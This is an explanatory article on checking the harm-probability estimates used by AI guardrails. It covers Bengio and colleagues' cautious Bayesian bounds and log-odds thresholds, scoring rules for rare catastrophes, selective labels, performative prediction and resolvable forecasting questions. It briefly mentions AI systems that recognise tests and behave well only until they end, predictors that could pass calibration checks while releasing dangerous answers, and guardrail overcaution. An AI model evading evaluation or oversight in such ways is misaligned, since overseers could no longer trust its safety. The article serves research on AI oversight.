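# Checking probability estimates for rare catastrophic harms

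## What is a harm predicate, and what would it mean to check its probability?

A harm predicate is a true-or-false statement about a harmful event, to which a predictor assigns a probability. One example is "A disease outbreak caused by people kills at least 100,000 people in 2028." Such statements are central to some proposals for safer artificial intelligence. In these designs, before an AI system releases an answer or takes an action, a predictor estimates how likely the specified harm would be if it did. If the estimate is too high, a component called the guardrail blocks the answer or action.

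Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* for estimating harm case by case, because tests before release cover only a sample of situations. An attacker may find a situation that the testers did not think of, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. A guardrail estimates the probability of harm for each query as it arrives, so the testers do not have to foresee every situation. But the estimate has to be about right, which is hard to establish for the worst harms because they are so rare.

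### Refusing on a cautious estimate

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues developed an early version of the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Theories that fit the data equally well can disagree about what an action will do, and nobody knows which theory is right. The paper represents harm as a variable H that equals 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The system keeps many theories of the world and weights each by its posterior probability, which combines how plausible the theory was before seeing the data with how well it predicted the data. Each theory implies its own probability of harm.

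Averaging those probabilities by weight can understate the risk, because the correct theory can be outvoted. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. The committee's highest estimate cannot understate the risk, but some members are less credible than others, so the method has to discount their pessimism. The proposed rule selects the theory for which weight multiplied by harm probability is largest, uses that theory's harm probability as the bound, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C.

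Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and put the probability of harm at 0.1%, 2% and 50%. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.06%, 0.6% and 5%, which add up to a weighted average of about 5.7%. The cautious rule selects the theory with the largest product, which here is the least plausible one, and returns its estimate of 50%. If the threshold C is 10%, averaging allows the action and the cautious rule blocks it.

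The guarantee behind this rule requires that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, that the true theory has some weight from the start, and that there is enough data. A variant for data that shift over time ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that holds at least a chosen share of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. It then returns the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. In the example, with the same evidence, a share of 20% drops the pessimistic theory and gives a bound of 2%, while a share of 5% keeps it and gives 50%. Which shares are safe depends on how much weight the true theory had at the start, which no one knows in practice.

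Bengio and colleagues tried both rules in a simulated game small enough for exact calculation. They acknowledged that they had no limit on how far the bound might overstate harm, no worked-out way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a variable with probabilities, and no correction for a learned estimator's errors.

### The rise in the odds of harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design from a team at LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, and its partners. The design is a predictor that learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of data. The statement must assert something definite, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", so "Red is the best color" does not qualify. The designers choose the harm predicate H, which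 is also a statement of this kind.

The guardrail uses two estimates of H: one on the supposition that the system releases a given answer, the other on the supposition that it withholds that answer and treats all other queries as before. It compares them as log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

rise = logit Q(H | c, release the answer) − logit Q(H | c, withhold the answer)

Q stands for the predictor's estimate and c for the context, which normally includes the query and may include earlier ones. If the rise in the estimated probability of harm reaches a threshold α, the system gives no prediction. Because the rule uses only this rise, it doesn't count risk that would exist without the prediction. The rule also depends on silence being the safe default, and Bengio and colleagues note that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

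When probabilities are small, a rise in log-odds depends almost entirely on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Going from 0.3% to 0.6% raises the log-odds by 0.70, and going from one in a million to two in a million raises them by 0.69, although the first change adds three thousand times as much probability of catastrophe. Because the design uses log-odds, anyone checking the predictor has to establish that its small estimates are right to within a modest factor, not just that they are small, at least down to the floor that the design sets to keep the logarithms finite.

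A second threshold, A_safe, applies to the system as a whole. It caps the rise in the log-odds of H over the entire deployment, compared with a system that never answers anything. Answers that each pass the per-answer threshold, α, can together exceed A_safe. Suppose each of 10,000 answers lifts the probability of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.3001%. Each is a rise of about 0.0003 in log-odds, which any workable α would allow. If the effects added up on the log-odds scale, together they would take the probability to nearly 8%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many locally acceptable releases might combine in this way. For each harm and each deployment, someone therefore has to check, or assume, that the total stays under A_safe.

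### What the safety argument leaves open

The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose deployment behind the guardrail would push the rise above A_safe. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates and nothing in the training rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They concede that neither can be computed directly in practice, so LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

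The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold given the same starting assumptions and data, rather than by what would actually happen. Suppose nothing in the data suggests that some laboratory advice is hazardous. The ideal estimate of harm is then low, a well-trained predictor reproduces it, and the guardrail releases the advice. The theorem does not count this as a failure, even if the advice is in fact hazardous. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power from its scope, and they treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards at all as a separate question.

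They also leave the choice of H to the designers, calling it an "important and very difficult normative question". The guardrail should tolerate some vagueness in H, because the predictor is supposed to spread its probability over the possible readings, so a hazardous reading raises the estimate and makes refusal more likely.

Setting low thresholds for refusal makes the system err on the side of caution, which helps when the size of the errors in its harm estimates is roughly known. It does little about a hazard that is missing from every theory the system finds plausible, because there is then no cautious theory to select. If the size of the errors is unknown, the safety margin may be too small to matter or so large that the system refuses nearly everything, which is the overcaution problem that the 2024 paper left unsolved. Choosing a sensible margin requires some measure of how far the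 harm estimates are from reality, and that measure cannot come from the posterior that produced them.

### How to score a probability

Weather forecasting has the standard methods for checking probabilities. The U.S. National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the event in a forecast of a 20% chance of rain as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point during a specified period of one to twelve hours. Because the amount, place and period are fixed, a rain gauge can show whether the event happened. A question is resolvable when a stated procedure can settle it by a stated date. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes, what counts as no, and who decides from which source.

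A 20% chance of rain means that rain should fall in two of every ten such weather situations, as the meteorologist Jason Samenow explained in NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014). One wet afternoon therefore does not refute the forecast. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, is a property of a long run of forecasts rather than a single one.

Calibration alone is a low bar. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who announces 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 5% on half the days and 35% on the other half, and be right about both frequencies. The Brier score separates the two. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, with lower values better:

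Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated on occasion i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster who always gives the same probability averages 0.16, and the better one averages 0.1375. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out the classic decomposition that explains this difference. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, which is zero for both forecasters here, and a refinement part, which shrinks as the forecasts better separate the days when the event happens from the days when it doesn't.

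The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of rain scores 1.61 if it rains and 0.22 if it stays dry. Both scores are strictly proper, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines as meaning that the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. Both are also used routinely outside meteorology. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open scores its participants with the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar platform, uses the logarithmic score.

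Propriety matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose a score penalized a forecast by its distance from the outcome, without squaring it. On a day with a true 20% chance of rain, the average penalty would be 0.32 for forecasting 20% but only 0.20 for forecasting 0%. If the true probabilities of harm were all small, a harm predictor would likewise minimize its average penalty by always predicting zero. The Brier score squares the distance, which removes this incentive. In the rain example, its average penalty is 0.16 for forecasting 20% and 0.20 for forecasting 0%.

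The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, still differ at low probabilities. If one forecaster gives an outbreak a 0.3% chance, another gives it 0.003%, and the outbreak happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.994 and 0.9999, but their logarithmic scores are 5.8 and 10.4. If the outbreak doesn't happen, neither score differs much between them. Since the guardrail works on ratios, the logarithmic score suits it better.

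### An outbreak and an attack

The outbreak is a useful test case because experts have estimated its probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That is a rise of 1.6 on the guardrail's scale, though it comes from a general capability rather than any single answer.

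This is close to a narrow predicate, meaning one whose thresholds, dates and sources are precise enough to resolve it. It specifies a death toll and a year, but it still needs a rule for what counts as "human-caused". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025), a similar question open until 2030, has such a rule. It counts an event as engineered if there is either broad scientific consensus and at least two declarations from listed sources, or a credible admission by whoever made the pathogen. The evidence need not be conclusive, since the organisers will accept a finding that an engineered origin is highly likely, so even a narrow question can depend on someone's judgement.

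Guardrail designers would probably rather use a broader predicate, such as "this answer contributes to a mass-casualty attack". It covers what people care about, but they could dispute whether it came true because it doesn't specify a number of deaths or a date. Whether the answer contributed is even harder to settle. Investigators might find it on an attacker's computer and be unable to tell whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

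The 2026 design partly avoids that last problem. H can be the attack alone, because the guardrail computes an answer's contribution as the rise in the log-odds of H when the answer is released rather than withheld. But each answer is either released or withheld, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A resolved outbreak question can therefore provide evidence about the predictor's estimate of the overall risk, but it cannot directly show how much a particular answer added, which is what the guardrail uses to decide whether to refuse.

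## Why can the estimate not simply be scored against what happens?

A meteorologist can check a year of rain forecasts against a year of rain gauge readings. This doesn't work for the harms a guardrail most needs to prevent. Large outbreaks are so rare that it would take centuries of records to tell a good estimate from one that is five times too low, and after human extinction nobody would be left to record the outcome. Also, when a guardrail refuses a dangerous query, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had answered.

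### Quiet years and the rule of three

Suppose that the probability of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths is p in every year, and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n years without an outbreak is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a value of p at 95% confidence, the quiet record must be so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance if p were the true risk:

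(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The result, known as the rule of three, is that n trials without an event put an upper limit of roughly 3/n on its probability.

The biosecurity panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% after a specific advance in AI. Ruling out a constant yearly risk of 1.5% takes about 198 years without an outbreak, and ruling out 0.3% takes about 997. Each year without an outbreak is 0.997/0.985, or 1.012, times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. At that rate, it takes about 247 such years for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

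| Years without an outbreak | Chance of this if the risk is 0.3% | Chance of this if the risk is 1.5% | Odds in favour of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 247 | 48% | 2.4% | 20 to 1 |

Even if the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of going 247 years without an outbreak is slightly less than half. An outbreak during that time would shift the evidence towards the wrong estimate, 1.5%, because an outbreak in any given year is five times as likely at 1.5% as at 0.3%.

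Settling for less confidence does not help much, since ruling out an annual risk of 0.3% at only 50% confidence still takes 231 years without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for centuries. The panel expected a single advance in AI to multiply the risk by five, so the absence of a catastrophe in the twentieth century is weak evidence about the risk in 2028.

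### What software engineers found

Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years when testing a single copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

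A possible shortcut is to remove bugs one at a time, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. For one program, the fitted line reached the required rate only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. The line would also have to stay straight beyond the range of the data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by a Bayesian route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a period t₀ without failure, and found that the probability of going a further time t without failure is

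t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any quiet period, then, the chance of another one as long is 50%. For outbreaks, 80 quiet years would leave a probability of 1/81, or about 1.2%, of one in the following year. It would take about 332 quiet years for the record alone to bring that down to 0.3%. So an expert who says 0.3% today must be relying mostly on something else, such as a view of how many people could make a dangerous pathogen and how many of them would want to.

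Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior knowledge can support a strong claim if that knowledge has a scientific basis, but the observations then add very little. In one of their examples, an engineer needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand. A successful test leaves the engineer confident in the million-hour figure only if the engineer more or less believed it beforehand.

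Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected some practitioners' conclusion that nobody should ask for failure probabilities for design faults. They argued that a calculation showing how little confidence the evidence supports is useful to whoever must decide whether to deploy the system. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator, and the program that marks each result right or wrong, could be trusted. A developer could likewise run a harm predictor on a billion simulated queries, but no one has a reliable way to decide which of the simulated answers led to an outbreak.

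### How little a better score proves

Proper scoring rules reward the true probability on average, but for rare events the reward is tiny. Suppose the true risk is 1.5% a year and a forecaster says 0.3% every year. The expected penalty in Brier score is the square of the error, 0.012², or 0.000144 a year. In logarithmic score it is

0.015 × ln(0.015/0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) ≈ 0.012

The unit here is the nat, which is what a logarithmic score comes in when it uses natural logarithms.

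In any year without an outbreak, a forecaster who wrongly says 0.3% scores about 0.012 nats better than one who correctly says 1.5%. In a year with an outbreak, the correct forecaster scores 1.61 nats better, which cancels the other's gains from 133 years without one. But at 1.5% a year, the chance of no outbreak in the first 45 years is just over a half, so the worse forecaster is more likely than not to be ahead for the length of a career.

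The random variation in scores from year to year is much larger than the average difference between the predictors. The average gap would take roughly 1,000 years to reach twice its standard error with the logarithmic score, and roughly 1,600 years with the Brier score. The logarithmic score uses the evidence more efficiently, but a company that has to choose a predictor this year can't wait that long for either.

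Measures that count right and wrong alarms have a different weakness. If the annual risk of an outbreak were 0.3%, a system that never warned of one would be right in 99.7% of years. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that as an event becomes rarer, the threshold that scores best on several popular measures becomes so extreme that the system always raises the alarm or never does. The paper proposes replacement measures that combine the share of events a system catches with the share of non-events it wrongly flags. In simulations, these gave stable thresholds for events as rare as one in a million. But a simulation can generate as many rare events as needed. With no outbreaks on record, the share of outbreaks caught cannot be calculated.

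Methods for correcting forecasts of extremes depend on the same missing data. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found that forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated for extreme outcomes. Their method uses past outcomes in each range to adjust the forecasts for that range, and it made predictions of negative electricity prices much better calibrated. Electricity prices sometimes fall below zero, so that range contains data, but the range for large human-caused outbreaks would be almost or entirely empty.

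### Pooling a million answers

Pooling the many millions of queries a popular AI system answers each year may not make up for having few years of data. Suppose a predictor estimates that each of a million answers has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to a catastrophe. The predicted total is 0.1 catastrophes. If the true risk is ten times higher, the expected total is one, but the chance of seeing none is still e⁻¹, or 37%, so a record with no catastrophes would not rule out a tenfold error.

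Adding queries does not solve the problem, because it does not add catastrophes. Suppose a system's answers together raise the annual probability of a large outbreak by a tenth of a percentage point. Each answer contributes one in a billion on average if there are a million answers, or one in a trillion if there are a billion. The expected number of outbreaks due to the system is 0.001 a year in both cases. An operator would get useful statistics only if the system were dangerous enough to cause several catastrophes.

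Pooling works for weather because every extra rain gauge has its own chance of recording a storm. *Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) describes data from Germany's weather service in which a single gauge records more than 40 millimetres of rain in an hour about once in 30 years. Across the 399 stations and 14 years in the data, that makes about 186 such recordings. Some of them come from the same storm. Hess gives the same warning about the radar figures, which count rain anywhere within 40 kilometres of a station, an area that contains five stations on average. But even if every storm appeared five times among the 186 recordings, that would leave about 37 separate storms to learn from.

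Overlap of this kind weakens the check much more when there are hardly any events. Suppose the million answers consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000 near-identical ones, all given to people following the same plan, so that within a group either every answer leads to harm or none does. If the true risk is again one in a million per answer, ten times the estimate, the expected number of harmful answers is still one, but the chance of a clean record is now (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. Harm would now come a thousand answers at a time, but so rarely that a clean record is almost no evidence against the higher risk.

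Real dependence is usually weaker. If answers come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.1, a million answers count for about 9,900. Nobody knows the correlation for catastrophic harm, and there are too few events to estimate it. Answers may be linked because they go to the same attacker, or because the predictor has the same blind spot each time a certain technique comes up.

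Butler and Finelli showed how misleading it is to assume that programs fail independently just because no joint failure has been observed. A common design runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote, so the system fails only if two fail together. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would claim a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, when the true rate was about 1 in 100,000.

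In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being hard for every program, however independently the programmers work. Harm predictors trained on the same scientific literature could likewise all overlook the same route to a pathogen, so consulting several of them helps an operator less than it would if their errors were independent.

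### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

In practice, people rarely score disaster forecasts year by year. They revisit them after a disaster, looking for someone to praise or blame. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. In 2015 the Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years.

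Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that judging forecasts in this way favours alarmists. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve, with a third of the variance predictable in advance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported the remaining uncertainty correctly. Another knew only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" had the same information as the best forecaster but added 2.5 to every prediction, an absurdly large amount on a scale where the standard deviation was 1. Their average logarithmic scores, for which lower is better, were:

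| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Best available forecast | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution only | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist did by far the worst. Over the highest 5%, the extremist did best.

If forecasts of a yes-or-no harm, such as an outbreak, are scored only in years when it happens, a forecast of 100% always scores best. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters can safely exaggerate because nobody checks the forecast if the disaster doesn't happen. Scoring only the years without an outbreak makes 0% the best forecast. A score that is proper over all years is no longer proper when the decision to use it depends on what happened.

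Lerch and colleagues examined scores that give extra weight to extremes and remain proper. The best forecaster again scored best, but the extra weight helped little. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified forecasts uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. The ordinary logarithmic score already comes close to using this ratio. On a yes-or-no question, one of the weighted scores, the censored likelihood score, is exactly the ordinary logarithmic score. So no weighting will get more information out of a record with no outbreaks in it.

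After an AI-assisted attack, there would be strong pressure to find out which predictors had warned of it. A predictor that warned about everything would pass that test. To prevent this, developers would have to write down the questions in advance and score the answers to all of them, including the thousands where nothing happened.

### Refusal removes the evidence

An effective guardrail prevents many of the harms that could be used to test the predictor. Suppose 1,000 queries arrive, of which 990 have a 0.01% chance of causing some harm if answered and 10 have a 10% chance. If the system answered them all, the expected number of harms would be about 1.1. A good guardrail refuses the 10 dangerous queries, which lowers the expected number to about 0.1 and so removes more than nine-tenths of the expected evidence.

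Lakkaraju and colleagues described a problem of this kind in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if the judge releases them. Detention therefore censors the outcome that a risk-assessment tool is meant to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) puts it. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, because a judge thought them safe enough to release.

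Developers may discover that a guardrail's harm estimate was too low if it releases an answer and harm follows, but they can't discover that an estimate was too high if the guardrail refused the query. Refusal therefore hides overcaution more than it hides underestimates, which is reassuring for safety. But the released answers are also those with the lowest estimated risk, so any underestimates among them are likely to stay hidden because too few harmful events occur to reveal them.

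Learning only from released cases can also make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small artificial example resembling a loan decision. The model has a single adjustable number, between zero and some maximum, and raising it increases one group's score while lowering the other's. Training on data from all applicants would set the number to zero. But the lender accepts only the first group, a tenth of the applicants, and retraining on that group alone pushes the number to its maximum, as far from the right answer as the model allows. This happens even though the applicants don't react to the model.

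Valdrighi and colleagues propose using limits instead of labels. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets the lowest and highest plausible probability of repayment and trains the model against the worse case. The resulting error depends on the share of rejected applicants and how far apart the limits are. In lending, data on previously accepted applicants can narrow the limits. For a kind of weapons query that every system has always refused, plausible limits on the harm might differ by a factor of a thousand, which is a serious problem for a guardrail that uses ratios.

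Another way to fill the gap is to ask experts. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients with uncertain neurological prospects, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. When an outcome is missing, the evaluation uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Biosecurity experts could give similar opinions about refused queries. This would be a useful test of whether the predictor agrees with experts, but the experts haven't seen the outcomes either.

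Evaluators of bail decisions can sometimes compare judges, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would detain. Similarly, for common harms, the records of AI systems with weaker guardrails might show what happens after they give answers that a stricter system would withhold. For outbreaks, there are still too few events for this comparison, and the developer of the stricter system would also need access to a competitor's logs.

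If developers test a new predictor on an older system's logs, the test has these gaps too. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the central difficulty in assessing new decision tools is that the available data come from the decision system the tool is meant to improve. If the old guardrail refused every question about a certain virus, the logs contain no evidence on whether the new one is right to allow some of them.

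### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts, called performative, change their own outcomes. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would act on a published forecast and so defeat it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that traffic predictions can have this effect too, because drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be jammed. The study of performative forecasts in machine learning began with a 2020 paper that Juan Carlos Perdomo co-wrote.

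A guardrail is an extreme case of an estimate affecting the outcome it predicts. Suppose a simplified guardrail refuses whenever the estimated probability of harm is 1% or more, and answering a particular query would lead to harm 5% of the time. If the estimate is 5%, or any other value of at least 1%, the system refuses and, we assume, no harm follows. If the estimate is below 1%, the system answers and harm follows 5% of the time. In both cases, the estimate differs from the resulting rate of harm.

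Economists proved in the 1950s that a forecast can come true despite influencing the outcome, if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. A refusal threshold makes the outcome jump suddenly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomized predictors can match the outcomes on average even then. In the example, such a predictor could give an estimate just under 1% a fifth of the time and exactly 1% otherwise. Its estimates would average about 1%, and harm would follow about 1% of the queries. It would look well calibrated while releasing a fifth of the dangerous answers. Perdomo similarly warns, based on other examples, that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

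The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose avoids the contradiction because it estimates the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, so a figure of 5% can be correct even though the guardrail then refuses. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), predictions from tools that warn of patients' deterioration in intensive care can be treated similarly, as the risk if the tool were not in use. This makes a high estimate coherent, but when the guardrail refuses a query, the estimate can't be tested because the answer is never released.

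Developers should also be wary of retraining a predictor on records from its own deployment. The queries it refused would appear in those records as harmless, and the next version might learn that they were safe. The 2026 design rules out such feedback for a separate reason. Its safety argument requires that deployment outcomes play no part in training or in selecting later predictors, because otherwise training could favour predictors that steer events. So even if outcomes were plentiful, developers who chose which predictors to keep by their track records would weaken that argument.

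### Plots that fail or stay secret

Investigators' records may differ from what happened. Suppose a system gives someone useful advice on growing a pathogen, and the police arrest that person a week before the planned attack. A harm predicate about 100,000 deaths correctly resolves as no, but the record gives no sign that the advice was dangerous. If the police stop nine plots out of ten, the number of attacks reflects policing as much as the number of people with dangerous knowledge, and it will change if policing changes. Treating foiled plots as near misses could recover some of this information, if the authorities make the plots public.

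Secrecy can distort the score. Suppose half of all deliberate outbreaks pass for natural ones. Over a long enough record, a predictor that correctly puts the annual risk at 0.3% would seem to overestimate it twofold, because the recorded frequency would be 0.15%. Developers who corrected for this would train the predictor to underestimate the risk. Intelligence services may also know about an attempt that they can't disclose, which would leave the people who score the predictor with a less accurate record than the government has.

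A refusal can also fail without leaving a trace. The person may get the same information from another AI system or a textbook and carry out the attack. The log shows a refusal, and an investigator who doesn't know about the second source can't tell whether the refusal made any difference.

### One world observed out of two

The guardrail compares the world with the answer to the world without it, and even a complete and accurate record would cover only one of them.

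Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they give the drug to a random half of a large group and compare the averages. An AI operator could do the same with minor harms. For example, it could answer a random half of borderline queries about home repairs and ask all the users a month later whether they had hurt themselves. Randomising removes the selective-labels problem for these queries, because the answered ones are a fair sample of all of them. The comparison estimates the average effect of answering, not the effect of any one answer, but the average is close to what the guardrail needs.

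Suppose answering doubles the risk of injury from 1% to 2%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), the trial needs about 2,300 queries in each half. The expected number of injuries is about 23 among the users who got no answer and 46 among those who got one. An ethics committee might well accept this if the injuries were minor and the users had agreed to take part.

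The rarer the harm, the more queries the trial needs, but the number of harms that must occur stays almost the same. Detecting a doubling from one in ten million to two in ten million takes about 235 million queries in each half of the trial, with about 24 harms expected in one half and 47 in the other. If each harm were an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the additional outbreaks caused by answering would kill more than two million people.

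Such a trial would not even work as designed. Investigators can assign a minor injury to one half of the trial because it happens to one user, but a large outbreak would affect users in both halves. Unless investigators could trace the outbreak to a particular answer, they would have to count it for both halves or for neither. Randomised release can therefore check a predictor only on minor harms, and whether success on those is evidence of accuracy on catastrophes is a separate question.

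### Survivors cannot observe extinction

Some catastrophes would leave nobody alive to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates based on the historical record. Scientists infer the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often such events happened in the past. But no record that people examine can include an event severe enough to have prevented people from existing.

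A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Let P be the share of planets that suffer a certain catastrophe, and Q the chance that a planet still has observers afterwards. Assume that all the other planets have observers. Among planets with observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose half of all planets suffer the catastrophe, and observers remain on a tenth of those and on all the others. The share of planets with observers that have suffered the catastrophe is then 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Observers who took their planets' histories at face value would put the risk at 9% when it was really 50%. As Q, the fraction of affected planets that still have observers, approaches zero, so does this share, even if the true risk P is high.

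How far to correct for this depends on whether one's own existence counts as evidence, which is disputed in the theory of probability. If it does, people have reason to believe they live in a low-risk world, because more observers exist where the risk is low. They can then treat survival as evidence of safety, much as an ordinary calculation would. But if existence is taken as given, survivors were bound to find a record without extinctions, so that record is not evidence about the risk.

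This problem mostly doesn't affect the running example, because an outbreak with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000, and the survivors could count it. But anyone who is around to score a forecast that humanity goes extinct by 2100 will find that it didn't happen, so a forecaster who always says 0% gets a perfect score whenever such a forecast is scored.

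## How do forecasting tournaments write questions that can be settled?

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities for future events and score them once the outcomes are known. Catastrophes are too rare to learn from, even in tournaments, but organisers have had to deal with another problem that people who predict harms share: getting people to agree afterwards on whether an event happened. If two careful people could read the same reports and disagree about whether an outbreak was an attack, a score based on either reading would mean little.

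### The clairvoyance test

A common check on a draft question is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what the writer meant. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give examples that do not easily pass, such as whether two countries will be at war and whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not supply. A clairvoyant could foresee all the fighting between two countries and still not know whether to call it a war, because governments now seldom declare war and speak of "special military operations" instead.

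"An AI-assisted mass-casualty attack" fails for the same reason. The clairvoyant would have to ask how many casualties are enough, whether the injured count, and how much the AI must have helped.

When a question can't pass the test, the guidelines suggest replacing it with several that can. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, a writer might ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), after whom Metaculus names the test, called this a trade-off between rigor and relevance: policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, but a tournament can only score forecasts of something like Spanish bond yields. He proposed clusters of small questions, each of which should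 shift the larger debate a little. Designers of a harm predictor face the same trade-off when they narrow a harm until they can check it.

### The parts of a question

A clairvoyant sees everything, but the person who resolves a question sees only what somebody has published. A writer therefore has to settle more than the meaning of the event. For the outbreak question, the choices would include these:

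| Part | What the writer has to settle | In the outbreak question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What each term means | Does "human-caused" include laboratory accidents? |
| Threshold | The number and its unit | 100,000 confirmed deaths, or estimated ones? |
| Period | Dates, with a time zone | Must the release fall in 2028, or the deaths? |
| Source | Who publishes the answer, and a substitute | Whose death toll counts if two agencies differ? |
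| Edge cases | Plausible borderline events | What if someone spreads a natural virus on purpose? |
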